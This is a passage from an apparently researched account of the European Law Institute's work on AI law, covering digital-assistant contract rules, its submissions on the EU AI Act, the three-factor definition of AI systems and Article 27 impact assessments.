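Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, called the principles "a major milestone in the development of the field of AI law" in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2022), published in the Institute's newsletter. He thought they were more focused and practical than the earlier Universal Guidelines for AI, which he had helped to draft.

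Rotenberg particularly valued the distinction between traceability and transparency. He connected it with the CJEU's June 2022 ruling in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about screening airline passengers' records for security threats. The Court had warned that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would undermine that person's right to go to court. Rotenberg's argument gives a good reason for Principles 5 and 6, but he was not a detached reviewer, since he had spoken at the paper's launch and later joined the advisory committee of a related ELI project.

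Dirk Staudenmayer, head of the European Commission's contract law unit, also spoke at the launch. According to the European Law Institute, he described the autonomy of AI as a paradigm shift in private law and said the paper would be useful to legislators. His encouragement did not commit the Commission to anything.

The clearest later uses of the paper are by its author and the Institute, so they are not independent evidence of influence. A 2023 ELI report quotes the paper's definition of ADM, and Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) presented all twelve principles again in slides from November 2025. Neither tests the principles as Gontarz tested the Model Rules against Polish law.

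### Algorithmic contracts and digital assistants

The Institute developed some of the same ideas in a larger project on algorithmic contracts, with Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell as one of its reporters. The Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* dates the start of that project to March 2022, a month before the Council approved the Guiding Principles, so it was not strictly a sequel.

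The project's interim report, the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), examined what would happen if consumers used "digital assistants", AI applications that could choose products and make contracts for them. In most of the 2022 paper's examples a business uses the system and an individual faces the result. Here the consumer may be the one using it, which changes the effect of several familiar principles:

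| Subject | Guiding Principles, 2022 | Interim report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The operator is bound by its system's decisions | The consumer is bound by the assistant's actions |
| Non-discrimination | A decision is not invalid solely because it is automated | Traders may not ban assistants without justification |
| Disclosure | People learn that a decision is automated | Consumers and traders both disclose their use of assistants |

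Because consumers would be bound, the report proposed that assistants be designed so that their users kept ultimate control. It also proposed protection against traders who manipulate an assistant, and clear disclosure if the assistant's supplier has a conflict of interest. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), the University of Reading's slides on the project, sets out a possible addition to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive that would give consumers a right, which no contract could remove, to use digital assistants.

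The report found the EU consumer directives it examined almost "ADM ready", needing mostly minor changes. This meant only that the directives could cope with digital assistants without reducing consumer protection, not that they were the best possible rules. The report left to national contract law the difficult question of whether a consumer is bound when an assistant does something unexpected, such as buying the wrong product.

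The second phase dealt with this more directly. The Council approved a draft on 3 March 2025, as the European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2025/4* (2025) records, and the Fellows adopted the final text on 15 April. According to the Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the text's 25 articles cover matters including the design of assistants, the contracts they make and their suppliers' liability.

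According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to an assistant's proposed action, or opt out entirely. Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about problematic traders they become aware of. Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions bind the consumer, so the attribution rule is more qualified than the simple one in the interim report.

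In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner, one of the project's reporters, recommends the new rules as a template for UK law. The wider debate about whether EU consumer law is ready for AI agents continued in CERRE's July 2026 policy note, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*.

The interim report had promised rules for contracts between businesses as well, but the 2025 text covers only consumer contracts. The European Law Institute is now working on both kinds of contract with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting is meant for legislators, while the new project is drafting standard clauses that companies and consumers could put directly into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the project's end date, four months later than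 an earlier Institute page did.

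## The Institute's submissions on the EU AI Act

The European Law Institute commented on the regulation of AI before the Commission proposed the AI Act, while the Act was still a draft, and after it entered into force. Lord Thomas was First Vice-President on the first two occasions and had left office before the third. None of the comments lists him as an author.

### The response to the White Paper, June 2020

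In February 2020, before proposing a law, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that set out policy options. The European Law Institute's *Response to the Public Consultation on the White Paper ‘On Artificial Intelligence’* (2020) lists four authors: the Model Rules reporters Schneider, Clément and Craig, and Wendehorst, then the Institute's President. The notice attributes the response to these four and does not mention a Council vote, so the response was probably expert advice from within the Institute and not an official position.

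The four said that public authorities lacked knowledge and faced a technology gap with the private sector. They suggested that impact assessments, which the Model Rules team had just begun working on, could make public-sector AI more trustworthy.

For private companies, the Institute distinguished physical from social risks. Physical risks are death, injury and damage to property from unsafe products and services, such as a delivery robot that knocks someone over. The Institute thought the EU could deal with these by fully adapting its existing rules. Social risks include discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and loss of control, for example when a recruitment program unfairly rejects older applicants. The Institute considered these risks much more specific to AI and harder to regulate. It recommended combining general principles for all AI, a list of banned practices, and detailed rules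 for defined high-risk uses.

The Act that the Commission proposed ten months later had a list of bans and detailed rules for high-risk systems, but it did not turn the general principles into binding duties for every system. The closest thing to a general duty concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to work with AI. A 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and companies and authorities now have to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

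The White Paper had already proposed special requirements for high-risk uses, so the four were supporting the Commission's own idea. The list of bans is a closer match, but the Institute's notice contains no evidence that the Commission took it from them.

### Comments on the draft Act, 2022

The Model Rules contain the project team's comments on the draft Act. The team addressed these comments to legislators in general, so they were not a formal submission to the Commission. The Institute's notice of its 2024 response mentions no separate feedback on the 2021 proposal, although the Institute may have given some.

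The European Law Institute team's main concern was whether member states could still require impact assessments. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and can prevent national laws on the same subject. The draft Act covered the use of AI as well as its development and sale, so it might have blocked a country from adopting the Model Rules. The team therefore recommended "opening clauses", provisions expressly allowing such national laws. It argued that this would not unduly burden the EU's internal market, because an impact assessment does not regulate how companies make or sell AI and sets no standards for the product.

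The team left open whether the EU had the power to impose assessments on national authorities. If it did, the team preferred that the Model Rules apply across the EU, with each country able to adjust the lists of systems that always or never need an assessment.

The final Act follows neither proposal closely. It has no general opening clause for national impact assessments, but Article 27 introduces a much lighter EU-wide assessment.

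The team also criticised Annex III, the draft Act's list of high-risk uses. It said the entry on critical infrastructure left out rail and air traffic, telecommunications and other digital networks. It also wanted assessments for systems used by tax authorities and by authorities that apply environmental or economic law. In advising legislators on what to put in the Model Rules' own list, the team encouraged them to go further than the Act. It reasoned that the Act also applied to private businesses and had to avoid burdening them excessively, while public authorities should accept closer scrutiny.

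The final Annex III closes some of these gaps by covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, including public telecommunications networks. It still does not list rail or air traffic, although separate EU product safety laws cover some of those systems. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, exclude tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the high-risk category for law enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission reviewed the Annex III list in May 2026 and found no immediate need to change it.

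The addition of digital infrastructure matches the team's comment, but the comment may not have caused it. The team had pointed out that the draft was inconsistent with an existing EU directive on network security, and others could have noticed the same inconsistency.

### What counts as an AI system

The Act applies only to AI systems, which Article 3 defines as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input "how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024) announced an article by Wendehorst and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler, who thought the definition was so ambiguous that it was almost impossible to distinguish AI from similar systems.

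Their solution was a "three-factor approach", which the Institute adopted for its response to a Commission consultation that opened on 13 November 2024. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024), Wendehorst and Nessler drafted the response, the Council approved it, and the Institute submitted it on 11 December. Pichonnaz, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Clément were among those who commented on the draft. Lord Thomas had left office more than a year before the submission.

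The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) lists the three factors:

- the amount of data or domain-specific knowledge that went into the system's development;
- the extent to which the system creates know-how during operation;
- the degree to which its outputs are formally indeterminate, meaning that no fixed rule settles which output is correct.

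All three features are matters of degree. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a clear case of an AI system. Its developers train it on massive amounts of data, it adjusts its behaviour to the conversation, and it can give many different acceptable answers (Groß 2025, *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*). A booking system that follows fixed business rules has none of these features to a relevant extent, so Groß places it outside the Act.

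Spelling checkers are harder to classify. The table applies the factors to three versions:

| Spelling checker | Data or knowledge in development | Know-how created in operation | Indeterminate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces errors from a fixed list | Low | None | Low |
| Learns new words from its users | Moderate | Some | Low |
| Also suggests better phrasing, after training on large amounts of text | High | Low, unless it keeps learning | Moderate to high |

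The first version is ordinary software, and there is a good case that the third is AI. The second could be classed as either, depending on the weight given to each factor. It is also debatable which factor covers learning from users. Groß counts it under the first factor, because the data feeds into later versions, but the Institute's wording of the second factor seems to fit it as well.

### The Commission's guidelines

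The Commission published its own guidelines on 6 February 2025, less than two months after the Institute's response. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in April that they were still awaiting formal adoption. The Commission adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The decisive element is the ability to infer, which a system can get from machine learning or from knowledge and logic that experts have encoded. The guidelines exclude four groups of systems with little or no such ability: tools that speed up established mathematical methods, basic data processing, classical problem-solving rules, and simple predictions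 such as averages.

Both approaches require a case-by-case assessment, but they can lead to different results. For example, a traditional chess program searches through possible moves and scores each position by fixed rules. The Commission excludes it from the definition of AI as a classical method, but under Groß's version of the second factor, finding solutions by such methods during operation counts towards a system being AI.

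The Commission's examples of AI include older language programs that analyse sentences using encoded grammatical knowledge. A fairly simple grammar checker could therefore qualify, even if it never learns and its task usually has one correct answer. At the Institute's webinar on 19 February 2025, Wendehorst and Nessler warned that the Commission's guidelines could misclassify spelling and grammar checkers as AI.

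This mistake would rarely matter much, since the Act would impose few duties on a spelling checker even if it counted as an AI system. The definition matters much more for credit scoring, which is a high-risk use under the Act. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome such as default. The guidelines mention it among the methods outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that this exclusion applies only when the method is used to improve mathematical optimisation, and that other uses remain within the Act.

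The three factors would give a lender less room to argue that its credit score is not AI. Such a score draws on data about many past borrowers, and no formal rule determines the correct rating for a new borrower. If the score still fell outside the definition, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the lender. The lender could still be subject to Article 22 GDPR, which does not depend on whether a system uses AI.

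The replies at the webinar were polite but noncommittal, and the Institute's account does not record either speaker endorsing the three factors. Karine Perset of the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definition of AI closely resembles the Act's, called for further refinement in future consultations. Tatjana Evas of the Commission said that feedback would continue to inform the rules and that the Commission remained committed to refining its guidelines.

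The version the Commission adopted in July does not use the three factors. In it, the Commission says it took the consultation into account, but names no respondents. The Institute's criticism of the definition has received more support than its solution. In *What are AI systems*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) still find the requirement to "infer" vague when they apply it to real examples.

### Article 27 and the Model Rules

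Article 27 of the Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The table compares Article 27, as adopted in 2024, with the Model Rules.

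| | Model Rules | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Public authorities and private bodies with public functions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems |
| Which systems | Any algorithmic system that the law lists or that screening rates as at least a substantial risk | AI systems on the Act's high-risk list, except those for critical infrastructure |
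| Outside audit | An independent expert board, for high-risk systems | None required |
| Public consultation | At least 30 days, for high-risk systems | None required, though a recital suggests involving affected groups and experts |
| Publication | The report, with any secrets removed | Public authorities enter a summary in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public |
| Updates | After six months of use, then every two years | When the user considers the information out of date |

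Article 27 covers more of the private sector than the Model Rules do. The test case for the Guiding Principles is a health insurer whose app sets premiums. That insurer would have to assess the app under Article 27 but not under the Model Rules.

The Model Rules cover more kinds of software than the AI Act. The Polish job centres' profiling program, for example, followed rules that officials had written, so it would probably not count as an AI system under the Act, and Article 27 would not have required an assessment.

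The Model Rules also require a broader report, covering the system's benefits, necessity and alternatives. Under Article 27, the organisation sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but the public may see only a summary. Journalists and claimants would therefore have much less information than under the Model Rules. The European Commission says it is preparing guidelines with a template for the assessment.

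Neither assessment works as a licence. Other parts of the Act, however, are stricter than the Model Rules, because high-risk systems must also meet binding standards. A market surveillance authority can require corrective measures for a system that endangers fundamental rights, even if it complies with the Act. The benefits office that knowingly uses a program that makes more errors for disabled claimants might therefore face such an order.

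Article 27 was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations. By then the GDPR already required data protection assessments, and Canada had its own model for assessing algorithms in government, so the Parliament had several possible sources for the idea. The article's limited resemblance to the Model Rules is not evidence that the Institute influenced it.

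### When the high-risk duties apply

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties, including Article 27, do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before many of the duties would have begun.

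| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that will show companies how to comply.

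Public authorities have longer to comply for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the amendment passed, expected the existing deadline of 2 August 2030 to remain, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still includes an August 2030 milestone. A benefits system that an authority introduces before December 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before it has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

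The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the amendment did not change the Act's basic approach or core obligations. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, except for a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The Institute's own view of its impact

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, opened the 2025 webinar as a Vice-President of the Institute. He later spoke about the Institute's influence on courts and legal practice at an event in Madrid on 1 June 2026 marking its fifteen years. Vos (2026) called the Institute's principles and model rules "authoritative and influential" in *ELI's Impact on the Courts, the Judiciary and Legal Practice*, because the Institute is independent and draws on leading experts.

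Vos's main examples were two texts from 2024. The Institute's charter of constitutional principles requires automated decisions to be transparent and accountable, and the law to specify which of them need human review. Its standards on judicial independence, the Mount Scopus standards, require judges to keep control of proceedings even when they use technology. Vos described the texts as "well ahead of the game". He said they reflected issues raised by the European Convention on Human Rights, the AI Act and Article 22 GDPR, but he named no law or judgment that had relied on them. His examples are better evidence that the Institute addressed these problems early than that legislators or courts followed its advice.

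The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that help judges apply the law. Vos observed that a judge could quickly approve hundreds of decisions that a machine recommends, but would not have time to check the reasoning behind each one. A forthcoming ELI report would generally keep AI from replacing judges, but would let the parties to a dispute agree to an automated decision if their consent was free and fully informed. Vos thought the first judgments made by machines would probably come about this way.

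He did not mention the Model Rules, the Guiding Principles of 2022 or the Institute's responses on AI regulation. The omission is only weak evidence that they had little effect, because his assigned subject was the courts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell had already spoken at the same event about the Institute's impact on regulation.
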